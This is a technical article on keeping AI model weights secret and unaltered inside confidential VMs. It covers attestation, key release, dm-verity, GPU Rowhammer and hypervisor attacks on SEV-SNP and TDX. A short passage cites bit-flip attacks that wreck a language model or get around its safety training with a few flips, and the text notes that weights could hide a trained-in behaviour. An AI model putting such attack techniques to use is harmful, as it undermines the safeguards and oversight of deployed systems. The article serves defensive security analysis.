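A CPU report doesn't show whether the card attached to the CVM is a genuine NVIDIA GPU or which firmware it runs, so the GPU needs its own report. Gu and colleagues intercepted the report exchange on an H100 to see how it works.

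During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into fuses on the chip. Gu and colleagues found evidence that only one component, the SEC2 processor, can access it. The GPU signs reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives at startup from a secret in the fuses and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware would lead to a different key. The GPU then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

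This certificate is the first of five. The second identifies the individual device, the third belongs to the NVIDIA authority that provisioned it, the fourth belongs to the GPU model, and the fifth is NVIDIA's root. A verifier running in the CVM gets the first two from the GPU and the other three from NVIDIA's driver. It replaces the root it received with its own copy, since a compromised driver could otherwise supply an entire false chain. It then checks the signatures and uses an online NVIDIA service to check whether any certificate has been revoked.

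The verifier fetches the report only after that. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses these version numbers to download the matching reference integrity manifests from NVIDIA. A manifest is a signed list of the values allowed for each record. It has its own certificate chain, which the verifier checks against another locally stored root. If a record doesn't match an allowed value, the verifier treats the GPU as not being in the expected state. If everything matches, software in the CVM can switch the GPU to its ready state. CENSUS found that the GPU doesn't run any work before that switch.

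The GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver itself. CENSUS points out that a malicious driver could interfere with the key exchange between CPU and GPU even if the GPU's report is correct. The driver therefore has to be part of the CVM's measured image, so that the CPU's report covers it.

The CPU and GPU reports also have to describe the same machine. Otherwise, an attacker could combine a good CPU report from one machine with a good GPU report from another. Intel offers a service that checks both reports together, but in April 2025 it did not work on Google's cloud, so CENSUS linked them by hand. The CPU report contained a hash of the server's certificate, and CENSUS requested the GPU's evidence over a connection secured with that certificate.

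### Sealing the key to one instance

In Trustee, open-source software that decides whether to release the key, a key broker receives the request. According to NVIDIA, the broker passes the evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with known-good values from a third component and can forward GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verification service. If the result satisfies the owner's policy, the broker fetches the key from storage and sends it to the CVM. By default, Trustee denies requests from any client that hasn't presented valid evidence, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation*.

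The broker encrypts the decryption key before sending it, so that only the transport key's private half can decrypt it. That private half exists only in the memory of the CVM that made the request, so a host that records the message gets only ciphertext. A second CVM started from the same image has a different transport key and must go through attestation itself.

### A refused launch

Suppose an administrator wants to copy the weights and edits one line of a start-up script in the guest image so that the CVM accepts remote logins, which the approved image disables. The administrator can make this edit because the first files a CVM loads must be readable before it has any key.

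Even a tiny edit changes the hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The edited script changes the hash of the start-up bundle, and therefore the value in the register. The CVM starts normally and requests the key. The chip is genuine, the certificates are valid and the challenge is fresh, so its report fails only the comparison with the reference values. Trustee returns "Access denied by policy" when it refuses a request. The administrator can now log in to a working CVM, but it holds only encrypted weights. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from Confidential AI, a company that sells confidential computing services, describes a design in which starting the approved program with different arguments has the same outcome.

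The administrator could try to get around the refusal by submitting an old report from an approved launch, but it would fail because it contains the wrong challenge. A new report from an unmodified CVM running alongside the altered one would pass, but the broker would seal the key to the unmodified CVM, so the altered one couldn't open it. Adding the altered image's hash to the list of approved values would work, so the list needs as much protection as the key.

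The same strictness makes maintenance harder. Each security update changes the image's measurements, so the owner must publish new reference values before customers can install it. The owner must also withdraw the old values, or an administrator can start an older approved image with a publicly known flaw and receive the key.

### Code and settings that escape measurement

A matching hash is reassuring only if it covers everything that affects the CVM's behaviour. The security firm Trail of Bits looked for gaps in a real deployment, WhatsApp's system for running AI features on users' messages inside TEEs. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, built it on AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues found in 12 weeks of work, eight of them of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's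 Private Inference* (2026) explains four of the eight and how Meta fixed them:

| Gap | What an attacker could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The CVM loaded settings after measurement | Make it load hostile code at start-up | Strict checks on which settings it accepts |
| Measurement left out the tables that describe the hardware | Define fake devices that can read protected memory | A bootloader that verifies the tables, so tampering changes the measurement |
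| The client took the firmware's patch level from the report | Pass off old, compromised firmware as current | Reading the level from AMD's signed certificate |
| Reports contained no fresh challenge | Reuse one report indefinitely on a fake server | A random value from each connection in the report |

The first two gaps matter most for key release because the attestation report stays valid while the CVM does something its owner never approved. In WhatsApp's case, the risk was to messages. A service that releases keys for model weights relies on the same kind of evidence, so with the same gaps it would send the key to a CVM already running hostile code. The auditors also found that the servers running the language models did not verify the GPU's attestation at all, and rated this high severity too.

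Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the issues and partly resolved four. The remaining eight are minor. Trail of Bits attributes the problems to implementation errors rather than flaws in the TEE model itself, but expects other deployments to repeat them. That seems likely, because the hardware doesn't show developers which inputs the measurement leaves out.

Running many programs on one machine creates another gap. Confidential AI sells a version of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers (packaged programs) across many machines, in which each machine is a single CVM. The CVM's launch measurements cover the software that starts containers, but not the containers themselves, because nobody knows at launch which ones will run. Two containers on one machine therefore have the same measurements. If the broker checked only those, any container on an approved machine could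 fetch the key to another customer's model. The company therefore gives each workload its own identity, which the broker also checks. NVIDIA's design avoids the problem by putting each group of containers in a separate small CVM. The host can still send commands to an agent inside the CVM, so NVIDIA recommends limiting those commands with a policy and including that policy in what the CVM attests.

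### The Weight Custody Manifest

Each vendor has so far built its own version of this exchange. The Weight Custody Manifest, which OPAQUE released in September 2026, is an attempt to standardize it.

Pogorelec describes the same sequence, from the single-use challenge to the sealed key, with GPU attestation only where the model's builder requires it. The builder can withdraw access later if conditions change. This should work reliably at the next launch, when the broker can refuse to release the key. A CVM that is already running has the key in its memory, so withdrawal works there only if the approved software deletes the key on request.

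The release is a developer preview consisting of a specification, a Python toolkit and a public test suite. Neither the test suite nor the public demo shows that the protocol works on a real chip. The suite's 91 checks all pass, but they test the protocol's logic on synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The demo runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key.

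OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers on Azure and Google Cloud. It also says that two independent builds of the toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files, which would let outsiders confirm that the toolkit they download matches its source. A builder who adopts the standard still has to test it on the machines where the model will run.

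### What a valid report proves

A report that passes every check shows that the measured software is on the owner's list, that the signature comes from a key the manufacturer certified for a genuine chip, and that the signature is newer than the verifier's challenge. These facts don't cover much of what an owner cares about.

**The code may have flaws.** A hash identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is well written. If an approved inference server has an exploitable bug, its hash still matches, and the broker releases the key to it every time it starts. The report also stays the same if an attacker breaks into the server after launch, unless the software records the change in a register. Reviewers can check the approved code for flaws only if they can rebuild the image from source and get the same hash. Trail of Bits rated WhatsApp's lack of reproducible images as a high-severity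 issue, and Meta has since made progress on it.

**A certificate identifies a chip but not its location.** heise online's *Writing Help* reports that WhatsApp's original design did not tie attestation to processors under Meta's control, so an attacker could have impersonated the system with any SEV-SNP processor compromised elsewhere. Meta added controls on which processors to trust. An owner who delivers a model to a customer's premises can likewise accept only the chips in that customer's servers. But the owner still knows only which chips are in use, and the customer can move them to a laboratory.

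**An attacker may have stolen the signing key.** Pogorelec points out that a signature is valid whether the key's use was authorised or an attacker extracted the key and used it. Researchers have extracted such keys through software flaws and physical access to the machine. An attacker with a stolen signing key can sign a report listing the approved measurements and receive the decryption key for the weights on an unprotected machine. Revoking the certificate stops this only after someone notices the theft.

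### Who must still be trusted

The trusted computing base of such a system extends well beyond the machine that runs the model:

| Party | What the owner relies on it for |
|---|---|
| Intel or AMD | Secret chip keys, honest certificates, correct firmware |
| NVIDIA | The same for the GPU, plus its reference manifests |
| Verifier | A correct verdict on the evidence |
| Key-release administrator | A policy that approves only the intended image |
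| Whoever builds the guest image | Software without back doors or careless settings |

The owner can do little to check the first two. CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and got the same hash as the version Intel ships. In April 2025 it found no way to do this for the TDX module, which enforces the isolation, so a verifier had to treat the module's measurement as a black box. Much of NVIDIA's GPU firmware is closed-source.

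Intel's Trust Authority service checks reports and returns a signed verdict. CENSUS describes the service as an additional trust anchor and shows that a client can check the reports itself, using certificates and firmware information that Intel publishes. This takes more effort, but the owner no longer has to rely on an outside verifier.

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a design that NVIDIA validated on Dell servers with eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs each. Fortanix supplies both the verifier and the key store. The model provider controls the key policy and has to harden the guest image, while the customer controls the infrastructure and whether the service stays up. The CVM needs an outbound connection to Fortanix to get its key. A site without internet access has to store NVIDIA's reference manifests locally in advance and run the key service on its own premises.

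Running the key service on the customer's premises puts it within reach of the administrator it is meant to exclude. Confidential AI runs its key broker in its own CVM, which stops the host from reading the keys in the broker's memory. The model's owner then has to attest the broker before giving it the key to the weights, and keep control of its policy. Anyone who can change that policy can approve an image that copies out the weights. The broker would release the key to that image, and every signature and hash in the launch would be correct.

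## What read-only means before and after the model is loaded

The claim's third premise is that the code, weights and settings stay as the owner approved them. Releasing the key only to approved code protects the model for as long as this holds. Vendors usually support the premise by calling the system image read-only, but "read-only" can mean at least five different properties, each of which stops different attackers.

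| Meaning of "read-only" | Effect | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| File system that refuses writes | Ordinary programs cannot change files | Changes by the operating system or by whoever owns the disk |
| Image with hash checks | Altered data causes a read error | Changes to data already in memory |
| Non-writable memory pages | Programs cannot overwrite the page | Changes by software that controls the page tables, or through faults in the memory chips |
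| Execute-only memory | Programs can run code without being able to read it | Reading weights, which programs need as data |
| Weights fixed in silicon | No software can change the weights | Changes to prompts and adapters |

### From file systems to silicon

An operating system can mount a disk as read-only, so that every attempt to write to it fails. This prevents accidental writes and writes by unprivileged programs, but an administrator inside the machine can turn the setting off with one command. The host can bypass the setting entirely, because the CVM's virtual disk is a file or volume on the host, where it can be edited directly. Only a hash check inside the CVM reveals such an edit.

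Memory has a similar setting. Processors look up every address in page tables, whose entries carry permission bits, and a write to a page marked non-writable causes a fault. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's GPUs have such a bit too. It restrains programs that can't edit the page tables, but the operating system's kernel and the GPU driver can edit them and make a read-only page writable.

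Execute-only memory hides code as well as protecting it. *Architectural Support for Copy and Tamper Resistant Software* (Lie, Thekkath and colleagues, 2000) proposed it as a defence against software piracy. In this design, each processor holds a private key. A software company encrypts its program with a session key, then encrypts the session key with the public key of the customer's processor. The processor decrypts instructions only as it executes them. It also tags every value the program produces so that no other program, including the operating system, can read it. Before data leaves the chip, the processor encrypts it and adds a hash that covers its address.

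This is close to what a model's owner wants today. The threat model was also similar, since Lie and colleagues trusted neither the operating system nor the memory outside the chip. They also ran into the replay problem, because a malicious operating system could still restore old data. But execute-only memory in the narrower sense, a page that programs can run but not read, can't hide weights, because the processor treats weights as data and the inference code has to read them to multiply by them.

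In 2026 the Canadian company Taalas came close to removing the loading step by building the weights of one model into a chip's wiring. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), a single transistor stores a four-bit weight and performs its multiplication. The first chip, the HC1, holds Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. A model with 70 billion would need nine such chips. Changing the model requires changing two metal layers of the chip design, and it takes about two months to get from new weights to working cards. AMD has since completed its purchase of Taalas for up to $2.9 billion, as *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reports, but hasn't announced which products will use the technology.

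Taalas did this for speed and cost, but it also gives the strictest form of read-only in the table. No administrator, driver or update can alter the weights on an HC1. The model's behaviour can still change, because the chip also has ordinary writable memory. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that users can fine-tune the model with low-rank adapters. An adapter adds a correction to a weight matrix W, so that the chip in effect computes with

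W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and adapters 16 columns wide, B and A together have 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. A small file can therefore change the output of every layer that it covers.

Fixing the weights in a chip also doesn't keep them secret. The factory has to receive them to make the chip, and someone with the right laboratory could in principle take the chip apart and read them from its metal layers. This doesn't matter for an open model like Llama, but a company with a proprietary model would have to weigh the risk of extraction against the protection from tampering.

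### How one hash fixes every byte of a disk

For models on ordinary GPUs, read-only protection relies mostly on hash-checked disk images. Linux provides these through dm-verity, which arranges hashes in a tree and checks only the part that a read needs, because hashing a whole disk before each use would be too slow.

Take the 70 GB model from earlier, stored on such a disk. The tool that prepares the disk divides it into blocks of 4,096 bytes and computes a 32-byte hash of each. One block has room for 128 hashes, so every level of the tree has about 128 times fewer blocks than the level below:

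| Level | Blocks |
|---|---|
| Data | 17,089,844 |
| Hashes of the data blocks | 133,515 |
| Hashes of those hash blocks | 1,044 |
| Next level | 9 |
| Top | 1 |

Hashing the top block together with a random value, called a salt, gives the root hash, a 32-byte string. The whole tree takes about 551 MB, or 0.8% of the model's size.

If an attacker changes one weight on the disk, the hash of its block no longer matches the hash stored one level up. Correcting that hash changes the block that contains it, so the next hash up must change too, and so on to the top. The attacker can recompute the entire tree, but the root hash will be different. To check one block, Linux hashes it and at most four blocks above it, 20 KB in total, and can skip hash blocks it has already checked and still holds in memory.

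All of this depends on the root hash being correct. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* warns that "there is no other authenticity beyond this point". In a CVM, the root hash goes into the kernel's settings, which the launch measurement covers, so one value in the attestation report fixes every byte on the disk. If the host edits the virtual disk, it causes a read error.

The owner has to check more than the root hash, because dm-verity has options that weaken its protection without changing the hash. One option logs corrupted blocks but lets the read go ahead. Another saves processor time by checking each block only the first time the system reads it. According to the kernel documentation, this second option detects only changes made while the system is off. A host could wait until the CVM has read a program file once, then swap the file on the virtual disk before the CVM reads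 it again. The owner can detect both options by comparing the measurement of all the kernel's settings.

The tree also covers only what is on the disk when the owner builds it. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* allows the encrypted weights to be in the image, on separate encrypted storage, or on a server from which the CVM fetches them after starting. The image's root hash covers weights inside the image. In the other two cases, the approved software has to check the weights itself, for example against a hash the owner put in the image. Otherwise the host could supply an older set of weights encrypted under the same key, and they would decrypt without error. A related Linux feature, fs-verity, builds a tree for a single file. According to documentation hosted by AlmaLinux, it makes the file read-only and checks every read, so an owner could use it for a weight file that arrives separately.

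### Weights in GPU memory

dm-verity checks data when Linux reads it from the disk. After that, the CVM decrypts the weights and copies them to the GPU, where they stay for days or weeks. The link to the GPU has its own protection against changes in transit, as described earlier. But the weights then sit in ordinary writable memory, and nothing in dm-verity looks at them again. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* goes too far when it concludes from its read-only root filesystem that "the running software cannot be silently modified". The check shows that the right software was on the disk. Whether it stays intact in memory depends on the isolation of the CVM and the GPU.

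Rowhammer can change memory without write access. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Repeatedly reading one row disturbs the neighbouring rows, and if this happens often enough before the chip next refreshes them, some of their bits flip. No program has written to those cells, so permission bits in the page tables don't prevent the flips.

Researchers have known of Rowhammer on CPU memory since 2014. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to demonstrate it on a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 GB of memory. Their program had no special privileges and shared the card with the victim's program, as can happen when a cloud provider divides a GPU's time between customers. They searched four of the card's memory banks and found eight bits they could flip.

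Lin and colleagues flipped only eight bits in four banks, but they aimed at a neural network's weights, the numbers that make it up. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with five bits for the exponent, which sets the number's size. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. In tests on five image-recognition models, average accuracy fell from 71% to 0.1% after a single flip. Flipping a bit in the part of the number that holds its digits hardly changed accuracy. The attack took up to 50 attempts per model, or about half an hour.

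Other groups soon found more flips, and the Toronto researchers found many more in 2026. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare the results on GPUs with error correction off:

| Attack | GPU | Flips per GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

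GPUBreach found few flips but did more damage with them. Lin, Yan and colleagues flipped a bit in the GPU's page tables, which gave their unprivileged program access to all of the GPU's memory. They could then read the weights of a language model belonging to another program, so tampering with memory let them extract the model. They also changed one instruction in NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library while it was in GPU memory, and the accuracy of image-recognition models fell from as much as 80% to 0%. Regularly hashing the weights in memory would not have detected this change, because the weights were intact.

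### Error correction and confidential mode

In 2025 the recommended defence was error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data. On the A6000, ECC corrects any single flipped bit in 16 bytes and detects two, but slows AI programs by 3% to 10%. ECC was enough against GPUHammer, which never flipped two bits close together. Three flips in the same 16 bytes can make ECC "correct" the data to the wrong value without reporting an error.

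GPUThor reached that point. In the tests with ECC off, Lin, Qu and colleagues counted 387 double and 2 triple bit flips across four GPUs. When they turned ECC on for the A6000, a double flip caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour and shut down the GPU. They also found one triple flip that ECC did not detect, which let them take over the host computer. Preparing the attack took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

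NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a consortium that runs shared computing for researchers, summarises the notice as saying that ECC alone is not a complete defence. NVIDIA advises operators to use ECC, restrict which parts of the CPU's memory a GPU can reach, watch for memory errors, and choose data centre GPUs where they need higher assurance.

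Nobody has published a Rowhammer attack on a GPU in confidential mode, and none of the three Toronto studies tested a card that supports it. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar left it to future work, and GPUBreach lists the effect of confidential mode as unknown. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, whose memory sits in the same package as the processor, as it does on the H100 and B200. GPUThor found none on an A30, which has the same type of memory. Hopper and Blackwell cards also have error correction inside the memory chips, which is on by default according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. This is encouraging, but researchers have often flipped bits in memory that resisted earlier attacks, and NVIDIA has said that Hopper and Blackwell may be affected.

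All of these attacks start with a program on the same GPU, and NVIDIA's confidential mode gives stronger protection by keeping attackers from running one there. It assigns the whole GPU to one CVM, so other customers can't share it and a host administrator can't send it work. The remaining threat is a program inside the CVM with limited rights, such as code that a customer uploads to fine-tune the model. An owner can rule that out by approving only images that run no outside code.

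The number of flips matters for language models too, because a few can be enough. *SBFA* (2025) reports an attack that breaks a language model with one flipped bit. The damage is usually obvious because the model starts to produce nonsense, but *SilentStriker* (2025) describes an attack that makes a model much worse with about 50 flips while its text stays fluent, so users are less likely to notice. *TFL* (2026) cites an earlier attack that gets around a model's safety training with fewer than 25 flips. For comparison, the 70 GB model has 560 billion bits.

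Attackers generally find such bits by calculating how each weight affects the output, which requires a copy of the model. Encryption therefore gives some protection against tampering as well as extraction. An attacker who can't read the weights can still wreck the model with random flips, but will find it hard to steer. Customers who run open models such as Gemma or Qwen in an encrypted vault don't get this protection, because anyone can download the weights and look for the right bits.

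### Changes that need no break-in

Someone with the right permissions can change the model without attacking the hardware. For example, an employee of the model's owner who can approve releases could add a few lines to the inference server. The build system would then produce a new image and register its measurement with the key-release service, which would release the key to it as it would to any other approved image.

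According to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, the company's build system registers the new measurements after each change, so an unexpected build fails verification. The system would also register a malicious change that went through it, so the customer depends on Cohere to control who can change the source code.

An administrator can roll back to an older approved image with a known flaw unless the owner has withdrawn its measurements. Signatures don't prevent this. Linux can check a signature on the root hash of a dm-verity disk, which lets the owner publish a new image without changing the kernel's settings, but the old image's signature remains valid.

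Other changes leave the measured image unchanged. Operators often keep the system prompt in a configuration store so that they can edit it without a new release, and many servers load adapters, which are small files, on request. If the approved software accepts either from outside the image, someone who controls where it comes from can change the model's behaviour without changing the measurement. Trail of Bits found a related problem in WhatsApp's system, where the CVM loaded settings after measurement. NVIDIA's rules treat any policy-relevant configuration as part of the measured image, so the owner must decide what is relevant.

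Deciding which prompts and adapters to measure is hard because customers who run a model on their own premises often have good reason to write their own system prompt. Doing so isn't tampering if the contract allows it. The model's owner could measure the prompts and adapters that only it may change and let customers set the others. Approved software can also record the hash of each adapter in a measurement register before loading it, so that a later attestation report shows which adapters are in use.

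### Version counters, public logs and reproducible builds

A version counter guards against rollback to an older image. Each image has a version number, and the key-release service refuses any image below a minimum that it only ever raises. Once the minimum is 8, version 7 gets no key, even if its signature is valid. The counter must be stored where an attacker can't reset it. A CVM can't safely keep it on its own disk, because the host can restore an old copy of the disk and the old number with it. The owner's key-release service is a safer place. A key-release service on the customer's premises has the same problem as the CVM, so it needs a hardware counter that can't go backwards.

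Old weights need the same treatment. An owner who encrypts each version of a model with a new key can prevent future launches of a version by no longer releasing its key.

The main defence against malicious updates is to make approvals public. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too large for its phones and computers. It commits to publishing the measurements of all code running on the service in an append-only log (quoted in ComputerBase), and it also publishes the software images. Apple promises that devices will send data only to servers that prove they run publicly listed software (quoted in Willison, 2024).

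Such logs usually rely on a hash tree like the one in dm-verity, except that it grows. Each new entry changes the root, and anyone who has saved an earlier root can check that the log still contains everything it did then. An operator can't quietly remove an entry or show different histories to customers who compare roots. The log doesn't stop a malicious image from running, but whoever releases one has to leave a permanent record. This deters insiders who hope to stay hidden, but only if somebody examines the entries.

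A developer can publish the image without giving away a proprietary model if the image is the generic loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend and the weights and architecture arrive as encrypted data. The log can then list a hash of the encrypted weights without revealing them, so outsiders could see what day the weights changed but not how.

Reproducible builds connect these hashes to source code that people can read. If independent parties compile the published source and all get the measurement in the log, they know that the running program comes from that source and nobody inserted anything during compilation. The benefit is smaller when parts of the image are closed, as NVIDIA's libraries are, because for those parts reviewers can confirm only that everyone has the same file. Weights have no equivalent, because nobody can recompute them from source at a reasonable cost, and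 reading them wouldn't reveal whether someone had trained in a hidden behaviour.

### Taking away the administrator's login

A machine that passes every check at launch can still be changed afterward if somebody can log in to it. Engineers routinely log in to ordinary servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* notes that, during outages in particular, a provider's administrators can generally use highly privileged access such as SSH, the standard tool for remote login. An administrator with that access inside the CVM could read the weights from memory, edit them or replace the inference server. Memory encryption would not prevent this because the administrator would be logged in inside the protected environment.

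Apple therefore left the login out of its servers. According to the passage that Gruber (2024) quotes, they have no remote shell or interactive debugging, can't enter the mode that Apple's developers use for testing, and lack debugging tools. A separate mechanism blocks code that Apple hasn't signed, so an intruder can't add the missing tools. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it kept the ban on privileged access when it extended the service to Google Cloud, on Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Model owners use the same kind of hardware, although Apple's purpose is to protect its users' data.

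NVIDIA's rules for self-hosted models are similar. The guest image contains only the inference server, the attestation client, start-up logic, GPU libraries, certificate set-up and health checks. SSH and interactive login are off, and a customer who turns them back on gets no key, as in the refused launch described earlier. Cohere says its vault also has no operational, debugging or support route around the TEE. Its attestation also checks that the hardware's debug mode, which can give the host access to a CVM's memory, is off.

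Removing the login also limits what an outside intruder can do. Someone who breaks in through a bug in the inference server can still alter the program and the weights in memory, but has no writable system disk to leave a back door on. Restarting the CVM restores the approved image and loads a fresh copy of the weights. This helps little if the bug remains, because the intruder can return, and it doesn't help at all if the intruder has already copied the weights.

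The drawback is that engineers can't look inside a failing machine. They have to rely on logs and metrics planned in advance, each of which is another way for data to leave the protected boundary. Each fix also has to wait for a new image and newly approved measurements. NVIDIA therefore allows a "break-glass" path for emergencies, subject to separate approval. The safest way to provide one is a second image with its own measurement. The key-release service can then refuse it by default, and anyone who checks the attestation report can tell that the emergency image is running.

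## Attackers who control the host software

An administrator who cannot log in to the CVM still controls the software underneath it. The claim's fourth premise is that this software cannot cross the protected boundary. The hardest test of this premise is an attacker who has full administrator rights on the host, including the right to replace the server's firmware, but never opens the case. Cloud providers usually keep customers from replacing firmware, so few people in the cloud could attempt this attack. On a customer's own premises, the customer's administrators have all these rights.

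### What the host still controls

A CVM depends on the hypervisor to allocate the processor, memory and devices. Asad and colleagues list the powers a hostile hypervisor keeps even when SEV-SNP works as designed. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) add control of the firmware to this list.

| The host controls | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Scheduling | Pause, copy or move the CVM |
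| Interrupts | Hold back real signals or send false ones |
| Memory map | Choose which physical memory holds each of the CVM's pages |
| Devices | Delay, drop or replace what the CVM reads from disk and network |
| Firmware | Change start-up settings or install an older version |
| Power | Switch the machine off |

Neither SEV-SNP nor TDX guarantees that a CVM will keep running. An administrator can therefore stop the model from answering, but this does not reveal the weights. The administrator's other powers are harmless only if the processor or the CVM checks every use of them, and most of the attacks below exploit a missing check. Shen and Qin also note that a hypervisor can use timers to interrupt a CVM after single instructions, which helps an attacker time an attack precisely.

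### Interrupts, caches and firmware tables

An interrupt makes the processor stop its current work and run a handler in the operating system. The handler may change registers or copy data as if a real event had occurred. Two attacks from 2024, Heckler and WeSee, exploit this by sending a CVM false interrupts. Heckler got past the login checks of two standard Linux programs. WeSee faked the signal that tells a CVM to exchange data with its host, which made the CVM's own kernel leak or overwrite its memory. Memory encryption doesn't prevent these attacks, because the CVM's own code does the damage. Most of the fix has to be made in the guest operating system, which has to treat such signals as untrusted.

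CacheWarp, also from 2024, undoes memory writes. A processor stores new values in its cache before copying them to memory. AMD's processors had a faulty version of an instruction that empties the cache, and a hypervisor could use it to discard values that the CVM had just written, so the CVM used the old ones instead. For example, a program that had just recorded a failed login might read an earlier value that meant success. In tests, the attack bypassed the login check of a server inside a CVM. It also recovered a full private RSA key from a CVM within six seconds, because one miscalculated signature can be enough to work out the key.

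StackWarp, an attack published in January 2026, moves the stack pointer, the register that tells a program where its local data and return addresses are. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* explains that the processor did not stop the hypervisor from setting an internal configuration bit, which could corrupt the stack pointer of a CVM running on the other hardware thread of the same core. The program may then use the wrong data or continue at the wrong place. A CVM's launch policy can forbid shared cores, and the attestation report shows that setting, so an owner who requires it should be safe from StackWarp even on an unpatched machine.

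BadAML (2025) describes an attack that lets the host run its own code in a virtual machine's kernel without exploiting a flaw in the processor. The host gives each virtual machine tables that describe its hardware, and these can contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs. If the launch measurement leaves the tables out, the host can insert its own programs without changing the attestation report. Trail of Bits found this gap in WhatsApp's system, and the image's builder has to close it.

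### Misdirected traffic inside the chip

SEV-SNP relies on the page-ownership table described earlier. AMD's Secure Processor, which also generates the memory keys, fills in this table when the machine starts. The table can't protect itself until the processor has finished.

In the RMPocalypse attack, a hypervisor could write to the table while the Secure Processor was still setting it up, and so control its initial contents. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers could tamper with CVMs and extract all their secrets with a 100% success rate. The server manufacturer MiTAC Computing (2025) reports that AMD reproduced the problem and released fixes. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists AMD's Zen 3 to Zen 5 server processors as affected, which were all the generations that offered SEV-SNP at the time.

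*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) attacked the same table in a different way. A modern AMD processor joins several pieces of silicon through an internal network, the Infinity Fabric. The motherboard's firmware, which SEV-SNP treats as untrusted, sets some of the network's routing rules at start-up. The Secure Processor should have checked that these rules were locked before relying on them, but it didn't. With altered firmware, the researchers redirected the Secure Processor's writes to an address where they were discarded. Set-up appeared to succeed, but the table kept whatever the hypervisor had put there.

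They then broke a fully attested CVM on a Zen 5 processor in two ways. First, they switched on debug mode only after attestation, because the attestation report reveals it. The host could then have the Secure Processor decrypt the CVM's memory. The switch took 1.59 milliseconds on average over 1,006 runs, and the CVM could not detect it. Second, they started an altered image and replaced its recorded measurement with the approved image's measurement. The Secure Processor signed the false value every time.

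*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) used similar misrouting to make the Secure Processor write to the chip's internal controls. The hypervisor can't change those controls itself, but the Secure Processor has the highest rights on the chip and acts on the hypervisor's requests. The attack worked on Zen 4 and Zen 5, took 1 to 25 milliseconds and needed no knowledge of the victim. It again let the attacker forge attestation and enable debug mode.

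*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces both attacks to the old assumption that start-up firmware and hypervisors could be trusted. AMD therefore let them configure the chip's internal network, and they kept much of that control even after confidential computing began treating them as adversaries.

### Intel TDX and the link to the GPU

Gu and colleagues cite eight works that found flaws in SEV-SNP and four that found flaws in TDX. Three of the TDX works, TDXdown, TDXploit and TELESCOPE, concern information that a running CVM leaks through its timing, caches or performance counters. Heckler worked on both platforms.

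The shorter list is only weak evidence that TDX is safer. AMD has published part of its firmware and more of its documentation than Intel has, which helps researchers find flaws. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to test Intel's internal network too, but gave up because the mechanism that checks its configuration is proprietary and undocumented. They do report that a Google security review considered hostile start-up firmware on TDX and found no weakness.

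The host can also interfere with the traffic between a CVM and its GPU. The exposed bookkeeping data that Gu and colleagues found includes the counters that track position in the command queue, which the host can alter as well as read. It could therefore reorder, repeat or drop commands. It could also tamper with the signal that the GPU has finished wiping memory. The researchers present these as possible ways to disrupt the GPU's work, and none of them exposes the weights directly.

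### The attacks compared

| Attack | Published | Platform | Attacker needs | What broke | Fix and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | 2024 | AMD SEV, including SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Integrity, then secrecy | Microcode update available |
| Heckler | 2024 | SEV-SNP, TDX | Hypervisor | Integrity | Changes to the guest system |
| WeSee | 2024 | SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Secrecy, integrity | Changes to the guest system |
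| TDXdown, TDXploit, TELESCOPE | 2024–2026 | TDX | Hypervisor | Secrecy | Depends on Intel's updates |
| EntrySign | 2025 | SEV-SNP | Administrator rights | Secrecy, integrity | Available; report shows it |
| BadAML | 2025 | CVMs that don't measure the tables | Control of the tables | Integrity | Builder must change the image |
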